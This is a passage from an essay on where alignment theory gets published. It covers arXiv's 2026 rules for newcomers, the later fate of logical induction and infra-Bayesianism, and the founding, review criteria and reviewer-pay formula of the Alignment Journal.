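Some forum users believed that arXiv's moderators disliked independent researchers without a PhD. Manheim had posted papers without an affiliation and had no trouble, and the mathematician with 28 papers had never had a problem either. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that moderators usually trust established authors and look more closely at new ones. The experience of people who already publish there is therefore a poor guide to how a newcomer will be treated.

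### Who can post on arXiv in 2026

arXiv has become harder for newcomers to enter because AI makes papers so easy to produce. In September 2026 it received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports. They led to almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and moderators, many of whom are volunteers.

Since 21 January 2026, anyone who has not already posted in a section of arXiv has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Of arXiv's rules, this one matters most to authors outside universities. Until then, according to Library Learning Space (2026), a first-time author needed only an email address from a reputable research institution. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people"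 from sending in rubbish, much of it generated by AI. *Math Endorsement* describes an automatic route in mathematics, but an independent theorist is unlikely to qualify, because it requires both an institutional address and previous co-authorship of a paper that somebody else submitted.

An endorser must have posted several papers in the field within the past five years, and should either know the author or look at the paper, but need not check that it is correct. In practice, a stranger asking for endorsement competes with many others. Monperrus, an endorser, asks for a full draft, skims it to judge whether it is a real contribution, and then runs it through an automated AI review.

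The newcomer's subject can also be an obstacle. arXiv tells endorsers to turn down authors whose work has no connection to current research in the area, and a computer scientist could honestly reach that conclusion about a new theory of agents. An alignment researcher who had published on arXiv might see the connection at once. Several people in the 2022 discussion offered to endorse forum authors, so someone known on the forum can probably still get in. The rule is hardest on people who know neither academics nor established alignment researchers. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher who disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation recalls being told that arXiv could not make exceptions. The letter proposed that arXiv's staff review such papers provisionally, but this would add to the work of people who already have too much.

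Another arXiv rule bans authors for one year if their submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check its text, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's offer to make changes. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced the ban in May 2026. After it ends, an author may have to get papers accepted by a reputable journal or conference before posting them. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv typically lifts this condition after three such papers and usually holds all co-authors responsible.

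The condition is a nuisance for a machine-learning professor, but a theorist who uses arXiv because no journal suits the work could be excluded for many years over a single invented reference. The rule also gives established researchers a reason to be wary of writing with people they don't know, although unknown authors need such collaborators most. Enforcement may be patchy. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the metascientist Reese Richardson pointed out that thousands of manuscripts a year could break the rule, and that staff would have to decide each case and hear appeals.

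Since October 2025, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's computer science section has accepted position papers and literature reviews only after successful peer review. The rule doesn't affect papers that prove theorems, but it would probably exclude many conceptual essays on alignment. Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might seek power, for example, went onto arXiv without trouble more than a year after it first appeared, but might not get in so easily today.

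The other restriction, introduced in October 2026, limits each person to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, as theHigherGeometer noted, but papers that a co-author submits do not. Few theorists will reach the limit, but it rules out the simplest version of a popular idea, in which one helper would convert the forum's best posts and submit them all. arXiv also tells endorsers to support only people submitting their own work. A helper could still prepare the files, but each author would need an account and an endorsement. The limit did not reduce submissions at first, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 papers in October.

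The risk of refusal raises the number of readers a paper needs to be worth writing. In the invented example, a paper that took 100 hours to write was worth writing for the field if it had more than 12 readers. If arXiv refuses it half the time and a refused paper is worthless, the author's benefit of 40 hours plus the 5 hours saved for each reader must exceed 200 hours instead of 100, which takes more than 32 readers. The true threshold lies between 12 and 32, because after a refusal the author can still post the clearer version on the forum.

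AI therefore helps authors without contacts by making papers quicker to write up, but it also hurts them because it has led arXiv to demand more evidence that an author is a serious researcher. A place on arXiv may be worth more as a result. Richardson thinks a complete paper there can already confer status by itself in computer science, much as a conference or journal does. The Alignment Journal's preprint requirement gives theorists another reason to care about getting their work onto a preprint server.

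### Whether being in an archive makes a result more useful

The best evidence that archives help later researchers comes from biology. Biological resource centres store living materials such as cell lines, check that they are correctly labelled, and supply them to other laboratories. In 2011, the economists Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied how citations to the papers that first described such materials changed when the materials moved into a centre.

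Centres tend to acquire the most important materials, which would have attracted more citations anyway, so Furman and Stern looked at collections that moved for unrelated reasons, such as a scientist changing jobs or a laboratory losing its funding. They compared citations to the associated papers before and after the move with those of similar papers whose materials stayed put. Citations rose by more than half after the move. The discoveries had not changed, so the increase must have come from how the materials were now stored, checked and distributed.

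This supports Dasgupta and David's view that institutions affect how much people use published knowledge. But it doesn't show that moving a forum post to arXiv would have a similar effect. Before the samples moved to the centres, a biologist might have had to ask a busy colleague for one and hope for a reply, whereas anyone can already read a forum post. The centres also checked what they stored, while arXiv's moderators don't check proofs, and a false lemma can ruin a year's theory much as a contaminated cell line can ruin a year's experiments. The study is probably a better argument for an archive of verified theorems than for arXiv.

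Direct measurements of alignment research don't settle whether results are found, cited and built on. In 2022, Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected forum posts and papers on alignment and sorted them into subfields with automatic text analysis. They found a fast-growing field with several lines of research developing in parallel, and thought that its preference for speed over formal publication made it hard for newcomers to understand. Their work maps what people wrote and where they published it more than who used whose results.

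David Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) studied collaboration in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve major conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. These researchers mostly work apart even though they all publish in academic venues, often the same ones. Krueger's advice to submit papers would make theorists' work visible to people who don't know them, but those people would still need a reason to read it.

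Nobody seems to have compared how often people build on theoretical results posted on forums with how often they build on similar results published in journals. Such a study would have to count links between posts as well as citations in papers, because a result can be very influential on a forum and have no citations in Google Scholar. It would also have to separate real use from mentions, such as a post that links to infra-Bayesianism only as an example of difficult mathematics.

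### Rediscovery in a neighbouring field

Complaints about reinvention are best documented in interpretability. In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a series of forum posts that interpretability research in the AI safety community had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of work.

One of Casper's examples is single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Safety researchers called this polysemanticity and explained it with a theory they called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Casper pointed out that other machine-learning researchers had long studied much the same problem under the name entanglement, and had developed methods for training networks whose parts have separate meanings. Researchers who search only for the new terms will miss those methods.

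Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024) looked at the history of the word "mechanistic" in this field and found that people sometimes use it for a particular kind of explanation and sometimes merely for work from the community that grew up around AI safety. This history helps explain the frustration of researchers in natural language processing, who had studied the insides of language models for years before that community became prominent. Saphra and Wiegreffe also recognised that the newcomers had brought energy and new people to the subject.

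Alignment theorists might repeat others' work more or less often than this. Agent foundations has fewer closely related academic fields, so there may be less to rediscover, but relevant results are scattered across logic, economics, statistics and philosophy, where they are harder to find. Forums are not the only cause, because much interpretability work with these faults appeared as papers. Referees can ask for a missing citation only if they know the earlier work, and a conference that picks its referees from the same community may not find any who do.

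### What became of logical induction

The history of individual results shows better how alignment theory accumulates. Logical induction started with more academic help than most forum work. A shorter version of MIRI's long paper on it appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on the theory of knowledge and rationality that logicians, economists and computer scientists attend.

Vanessa Kosoy was among the first to extend logical induction. In a 2017 paper, she considered a forecaster who knows only some regularities of the world, such as that every second coin toss lands heads. She described each regularity as a set of probability distributions and used a betting argument inspired by logical induction to show that forecasts can come to conform to every regularity that holds. She later made sets of distributions the basis of infra-Bayesianism, which therefore grew partly out of logical induction.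 Both are among the field's main theories.

The extension with the most academic involvement came from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Abram Demski of MIRI, who presented it at TARK in 2023. Logical induction concerns what to believe, and they wanted a similar theory of how to choose. Their agent has many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict more than it is getting, and can ignore those whose predictions repeatedly prove too high. They also worked out what happens when several such agents play games against each other.

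This work did build on earlier results, involved people at different institutions, and passed peer review. Conitzer is an established professor of computer science who could have worked on many other things. But he and Oesterheld already had a strong interest in AI safety and cooperation between AI systems, and Demski had worked on the same problems at MIRI for years. The 2016 paper does not seem to have started a large research programme among academics without such connections. One reason may be that the algorithm is far too slow to use, so it offers little to anyone who doesn't already care about the theoretical questions it addresses.

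### What became of infra-Bayesianism

For several years, most of the people who extended infra-Bayesianism knew Kosoy or worked with her. She and Alexander Appel developed it further on the forum, and their work included a version meant to let an agent reason about the world without assuming that it has a special place there. Others, including the mathematician Brittany Gelb, wrote explanations. Gelb's 2025 introduction starts from credal sets, the statisticians' term for sets of probability distributions.

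That name is a reminder that parts of the theory resembled existing academic work from the start. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formally justified the same worst-case rule in 1989. Infra-Bayesianism added, among other things, a way to update such sets on new evidence without making the agent's later choices conflict with its earlier plans. An economist reading the forum posts of 2020 would have had to work through a lot of unfamiliar notation to find out which parts were new.

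Kosoy later moved closer to academic learning theory. Her 2024 preprint studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines, where each machine's outcomes can follow any distribution in an unknown set. In 2025, she and Appel published a paper at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory. It generalised a framework that academics such as Dylan Foster had developed for studying how quickly an agent can learn to make good decisions. In their version, each possible model of the world can be a set of distributions, and outcomes can come from whichever distribution is worst for the agent.

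They then bounded the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best it could have guaranteed if it had known the right model. In two special cases, their bounds improved on the best previous ones, although they did not consider how long the calculations would take. A learning theorist can use these bounds without knowing or accepting Kosoy's views about AI. The forum posts gave such a reader much less to use, however interesting their ideas were.

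The paper is too recent for anyone to know whether outsiders will use it. But it already connects infra-Bayesianism to academic work, since Appel and Kosoy built on other people's theorems and stated their own in terms those people use.

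## Attempts to run a journal for alignment theory

Appel and Kosoy could publish at COLT because their theorems belonged to learning theory. Much alignment theory belongs to no established discipline, and people in the field have been trying to create a venue for it since at least 2021.

### The 2021 proposal

Adam Shimi proposed a Journal of AI Alignment in a 2021 forum post, because work such as logical induction was hard to publish elsewhere and rarely got deep feedback on the forum. Editors from the main alignment groups would send each paper to several reviewers, including one from another part of the field. Authors would explain how the research helped align AI and describe any danger in publishing it. The journal would publish the reviews, and nobody would be anonymous, since people in such a small field can usually guess who reviewed them.

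Shimi didn't expect the journal to create pressure to publish or perish. That pressure comes from employers and funders, and none of the big alignment groups was demanding papers. But for the same reason, the journal may not have received many papers. If no employer or funder rewards a paper, the theorist in the invented example has as little reason as before to write one.

One commenter thought that a journal exists mainly to certify work, which only a prestigious journal can do. A new one would start with about as much standing as the existing journal on artificial general intelligence. Another commenter had heard some safety researchers say that papers there were probably not worth reading, and had heard others recommend it for work that couldn't get into a "real conference". New journals often have this problem because they need good authors to become prestigious, and good authors wait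 until they are.

A third commenter worried that the journal would further isolate the field from mainstream machine learning, and that papers in such a narrow journal wouldn't help anyone get an academic job. Shimi replied that conferences matter most for careers in computer science, so the journal could accept extended versions of conference papers. This would help authors who can already get into conferences, but Shimi had proposed the journal largely for work that conferences don't accept.

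The commenter who raised the question of prestige also thought it was too early for a journal. The large AI conferences had begun to add keywords for safety, and the researchers who wrote the ten or so safety papers published in leading venues in the past year would soon be reviewing other papers. The commenter expected the case for a journal to improve within one and a half to three years, if conferences began to reject many good papers and more professors at top universities joined the field.

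Shimi tried public reviews on the forum instead. One suggestion from the discussion, to raise money and pay reviewers, came back a few years later.

### Two rounds of conference proceedings

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel began with a conference, because game theory and cybernetics had both benefited from an early conference followed by a journal. About 120 people came to the first ILIAD conference, in Berkeley in 2024. The organisers worried most that too few attendees would submit papers, but enough did, and the papers were good overall.

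Reviewing was harder, and the nine papers took more than eight months to come out. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel thought two months should be the limit. They had no experience of running reviews, and it was nobody's main job. They also asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. If one participant in five could properly check a given paper, there would be a 64% chance that neither of its two reviewers could.

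For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing the public reviewer abstract. With about two and a half reviews per paper at an average of $300, this came to roughly $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference. This may be because the pay depended on the report rather than the later discussion, or because the conference deadline had passed. By April 2026 the organisers had not sent the payments or asked reviewers about them, so the trial provides little evidence about how money affects reviewing.

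Reviewers writing a reviewer abstract had instructions to describe a paper's specific weaknesses instead of calling it weak, so that readers could judge for themselves. Daniel Herrmann wrote one for an accepted paper by Abram Demski about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have seemed best before it made any observations. Demski proved that under certain conditions such an agent never prefers to modify itself. Herrmann warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers who want new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", but he recommended the paper for its definition of a fair decision problem.

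Another reviewer, who chose to stay anonymous, described a result on random neural networks by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Aaronson is a prominent computer scientist, and some reviewers might not have written that under their own names. Authors and reviewers rarely quarrelled over the abstracts, though the organisers had expected them to.

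### What the Alignment Journal publishes

Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, a former researcher at Australia's national science agency, announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026 and became its managing editors. *An alignment journal* describes peer review as a public good that is under-supplied because reviewers get too little in return. Manheim makes the same argument about writing papers.

The journal is mainly for theory. A submission's central claim should still matter if every AI model, dataset and benchmark disappeared. It could be a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Editors will usually reject benchmark papers, essays that only set out an agenda, and reports of findings from inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

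Papers that pass this first check have to meet three criteria:

- Correctness: the proofs and arguments must be sound, and serious caveats must be prominent.
- Insight: the paper must improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems.
- Value: for at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing they could read now.

The third criterion requires the kind of judgement on which reviewers tend to disagree most, but a paper can meet it by being valuable enough to only some researchers. A technical paper on agents could therefore meet it with an audience of two specialists, though the same paper would have little chance at a conference that judged it by its interest to machine-learning researchers in general.

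The journal also asks for negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work, and attempts at a formal theory that failed "for an articulable reason". Gillen and Harwood's counterexample to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem fits that description. Byrnes's pile of notes probably doesn't, because he couldn't say exactly what had gone wrong. MIRI's abandoned project might not qualify either, since Soares didn't know whether the theory or its execution was at fault.

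Eight senior editors, including Hadfield-Menell, Kosoy and Murfet, decide policy and disputed papers by consensus, and usually recruit another editor to handle each submission. The seven advisers include Christiano, Irving, Aaronson and Tsimerman. These appointments answer much of the 2021 objection about prestige. But Kosoy, Murfet, Christiano and Irving also help lead four of the groups most likely to submit papers. An adviser can hear complaints against editors, but the field has so few experts that someone both qualified and independent will often be hard to find.

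The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave money, and NTT Research, Riedel's employer, contributed in kind. The journal charges authors nothing and currently belongs to a nonprofit, Principles of Intelligence.

### What reviewers get

In the founders' plan, reviewers are anonymous to the author while they discuss a paper, and the discussion is confidential. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. One reviewer writes the reviewer abstract and can sign it. Authors don't have to agree with the abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't get it changed.

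Reviewers get some public credit for checking other people's work, but the names of those who reject a paper stay secret. The founders admit that such a reviewer could unfairly block a good paper without anyone finding out. A reviewer who wants public credit also has a slight reason to favour acceptance.

Reviewers also get money. The founders published a tentative formula in April 2026:

- $100, plus $20 for each page outside the appendices
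- double that amount if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

For a 20-page paper, the basic fee is $100 + 20 × $20, or $500. A reviewer earns $500 + $100 = $600 for an ordinary review that arrives one week early. The reviewer who also writes the abstract earns 2 × $500 + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500 for an excellent review that arrives two weeks early.

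| Review | 8-page paper | 20-page paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the deadline | $260 | $500 |
| Ordinary, one week early | $360 | $600 |
| Ordinary, three weeks early | $560 | $800 |
| Excellent, on the deadline | $520 | $1,000 |
| Excellent, two weeks early, with the abstract | $1,020 | $1,500 |

For the longer paper, an excellent review that takes the full four weeks pays $200 more than an ordinary one finished in a week. For the shorter paper, the ordinary one-week review pays $40 more. The two pay the same for a ten-page paper. Doubling the fee for an excellent review adds little when the fee is small, while the speed bonus is the same for every paper, so the formula gives reviewers of short papers the weakest reason to be careful.

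Leaving out appendices may matter more, because theorists often put their longest proofs there. A 15-page paper with 40 pages of proofs in an appendix has a basic fee of $400, the same as a 15-page paper with no appendix. The founders have considered counting an "effective page length" for such cases, and they expect to change the formula as they learn.

A more basic difficulty is that editors can't monitor how carefully a reviewer reads a proof. Someone who spends 30 hours on it and finds no mistake may send in much the same report as someone who skimmed it. If one paper in ten has a false lemma, and editors call a review excellent only if it finds one, a thorough check of a 20-page paper adds an average of only $50 to the reviewer's pay. Editors could avoid this by asking reviewers to explain each main step in their own words and paying for those explanations whether or not the reviewers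 find an error.

Even so, the arrangement should reduce the volunteer's dilemma, because the journal covers at least part of the cost of checking. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable for reviewing, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Reviewing would then add 1.5% to 6% to that cost.

The founders also name several ways paying reviewers could go wrong. Reviewers may dispute an editor's opinion of their work or suspect that favourable reviews pay better, and editors may overpay their friends. Outsiders may think researchers have found another way to pocket donors' money. Some of the best reviewers can't accept payment, including most government scientists and foreign students on certain visas. The journal can give their fee to a charity instead, but the founders recognise this is a much weaker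 incentive.

### How far this departs from the priority rule

Under the priority rule, a paper that explains an existing result better earns little credit. In the discussion of the ILIAD proceedings, Riedel said the question was whether a few researchers would find a paper significantly more useful than what already existed, not whether it was novel enough to "deserve" publication. The Alignment Journal keeps this approach. It doesn't require strict novelty and accepts work that translates or synthesises existing ideas if the result meets the three criteria. A clear restatement of infra-Bayesianism for economists could therefore earn its author a publication, even though Appel and Kosoy had the ideas first.

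It is less clear how the journal would treat someone who came second with the same theorem. A shorter or clearer second proof might be the most valuable thing for some researchers to read, but one that closely repeated the first probably wouldn't be. The acceptance criteria don't include a promise like *eLife*'s not to penalise scooped papers. In Hill and Stein's model, such a promise would discourage rushing more than relaxing the demand for novelty would, because it would directly reduce the priority premium.

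Authors must also post a preprint under their own names before they submit. This puts a public date on each claim, so an author can establish priority without waiting for a referee. But an author could also rush out an unchecked proof and repair it during review, by which time others may already be using the false version.

Posting the preprint will be the hardest step for some authors, particularly since arXiv began to require endorsements. The journal also accepts preprints on four other servers, which cover economics and other social sciences, computational complexity, philosophy and psychology, but it doesn't accept forum posts as preprints. It makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server refuses, though its published rules include no exception for authors whom a server turns away.

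By asking for refutations, the journal extends the priority rule to people who find mistakes. On the forum, someone who finds a fatal flaw gets thanks and karma. If the journal publishes the counterexample, the first person to find the flaw gets a citable paper. People may then check important theorems without being asked, though they will have less reason to check obscure ones.

The founders also plan awards, such as a paper of the year. These would go to the best work rather than the first, but because few papers would win, they could bring back some of the competition that the acceptance criteria avoid. The founders noted that if most of the prestige comes from awards, it will depend on editors' choices, which are less transparent than acceptance decisions and harder to appeal.

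The journal's rule on prior publication is more conventional. Authors can't publish the same paper in another journal or conference, so a theorist with a result good enough for COLT must choose between COLT, which university committees already respect, and a journal they may not have heard of. The journal accepts an expanded version of a conference paper if it adds something substantial, such as new theorems. Adding proofs that the conference version left out is not enough, so the journal gives authors no extra reason to do this laborious work.

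### What the journal plans to leave to AI

The founders expect authors and reviewers to use AI freely and see little point in forbidding it. They are building tools mainly for the editors. One tool would check new submissions for mistakes that an editor could confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a calculation error. If it proved reliable, the journal might return a flagged paper to its authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism.

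Evidence from AAAI, a large general AI conference, supports this choice of task. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review a clearly labelled AI review as well as the human ones. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee reviewing rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI gave too much weight to minor points and was weak at judging a paper's novelty and importance. The survey was voluntary, so the ratings may not be typical, and AI has improved since then.

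A second tool would suggest reviewers. The usual software relies partly on citations to find related papers, so it can miss two groups that study the same thing under different names and never cite each other. Safety researchers writing about polysemanticity and academics writing about entanglement came close to this. A language model could detect the shared subject and suggest reviewers from each group for the other's papers. An outside reviewer might notice that a theorem was decades old, which referees from the alignment community could easily miss. The editor could quickly dismiss a bad suggestion.

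The journal may also buy specialised AI reports at about $30 to $50 each. Reviewers would see them only after submitting their own reviews, so that the AI's opinion didn't influence everyone. This precaution works only if reviewers haven't already asked a chatbot. A reviewer could earn several hundred dollars by lightly editing an AI review, and editors will find this harder to detect as models improve. The founders rely on reputation and track record to prevent it, which favours reviewers the editors already know.

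### The journal in late 2026

Early in the year, the organisers thought the first submissions might arrive in April at the earliest. They began later, by inviting submissions of selected papers. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

At about that time, the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and no published ones. The four papers needed nine reviewers between them and had three. Visitors could nominate themselves for the six empty places. This is unusual, although *SciPost Physics* also invites any researcher to report on papers it is reviewing. The founders hope self-nomination will attract people who already want to read a paper, which they consider a major advantage of forums. It's too early to conclude much from the vacancies, but they suggest that money doesn't immediately produce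 qualified reviewers for this kind of work.

Two of the papers suit the journal's purpose particularly well. One extends an earlier theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. The original theorem was that any sufficiently capable and general agent must contain a model of its environment. The other paper is an "anti-literature review" that concentrates on the limitations of ways to control superintelligent AI. Because arXiv restricts literature reviews, work like this may need the journal's exception to its preprint rule.

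The founders want to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. Doing so while matching each paper to the right experts would greatly improve on the first ILIAD proceedings. The founders decided against a yearly deadline partly because it forces editors to draw on a fixed pool of reviewers. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which covers how AI systems learn by trial and error, dropped its single annual deadline a week after the Alignment Journal opened. Its editors had found that when they assigned every paper at once, they ended up choosing reviewers for availability rather than expertise.

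A large number of poor submissions, many of them written by AI, could slow the journal down. Riedel expected that editors could reject such papers by hand at first, but didn't know how soon they would need automated help. This work would fall to the editors, who are unpaid and get less for their work than the reviewers do.

*An alignment journal* acknowledges that the project could fail by becoming a "status-chasing bottleneck", making good alignment research harder to find, or simply wasting researchers' time. The founders promise to publish turnaround times, the burden on reviewers and how satisfied authors are, and to continue only if the community and the editors think the journal is useful. These figures could show that the journal is fast and popular, but someone would have to recheck the proofs in accepted papers to find out whether its reviewers catch false lemmas.
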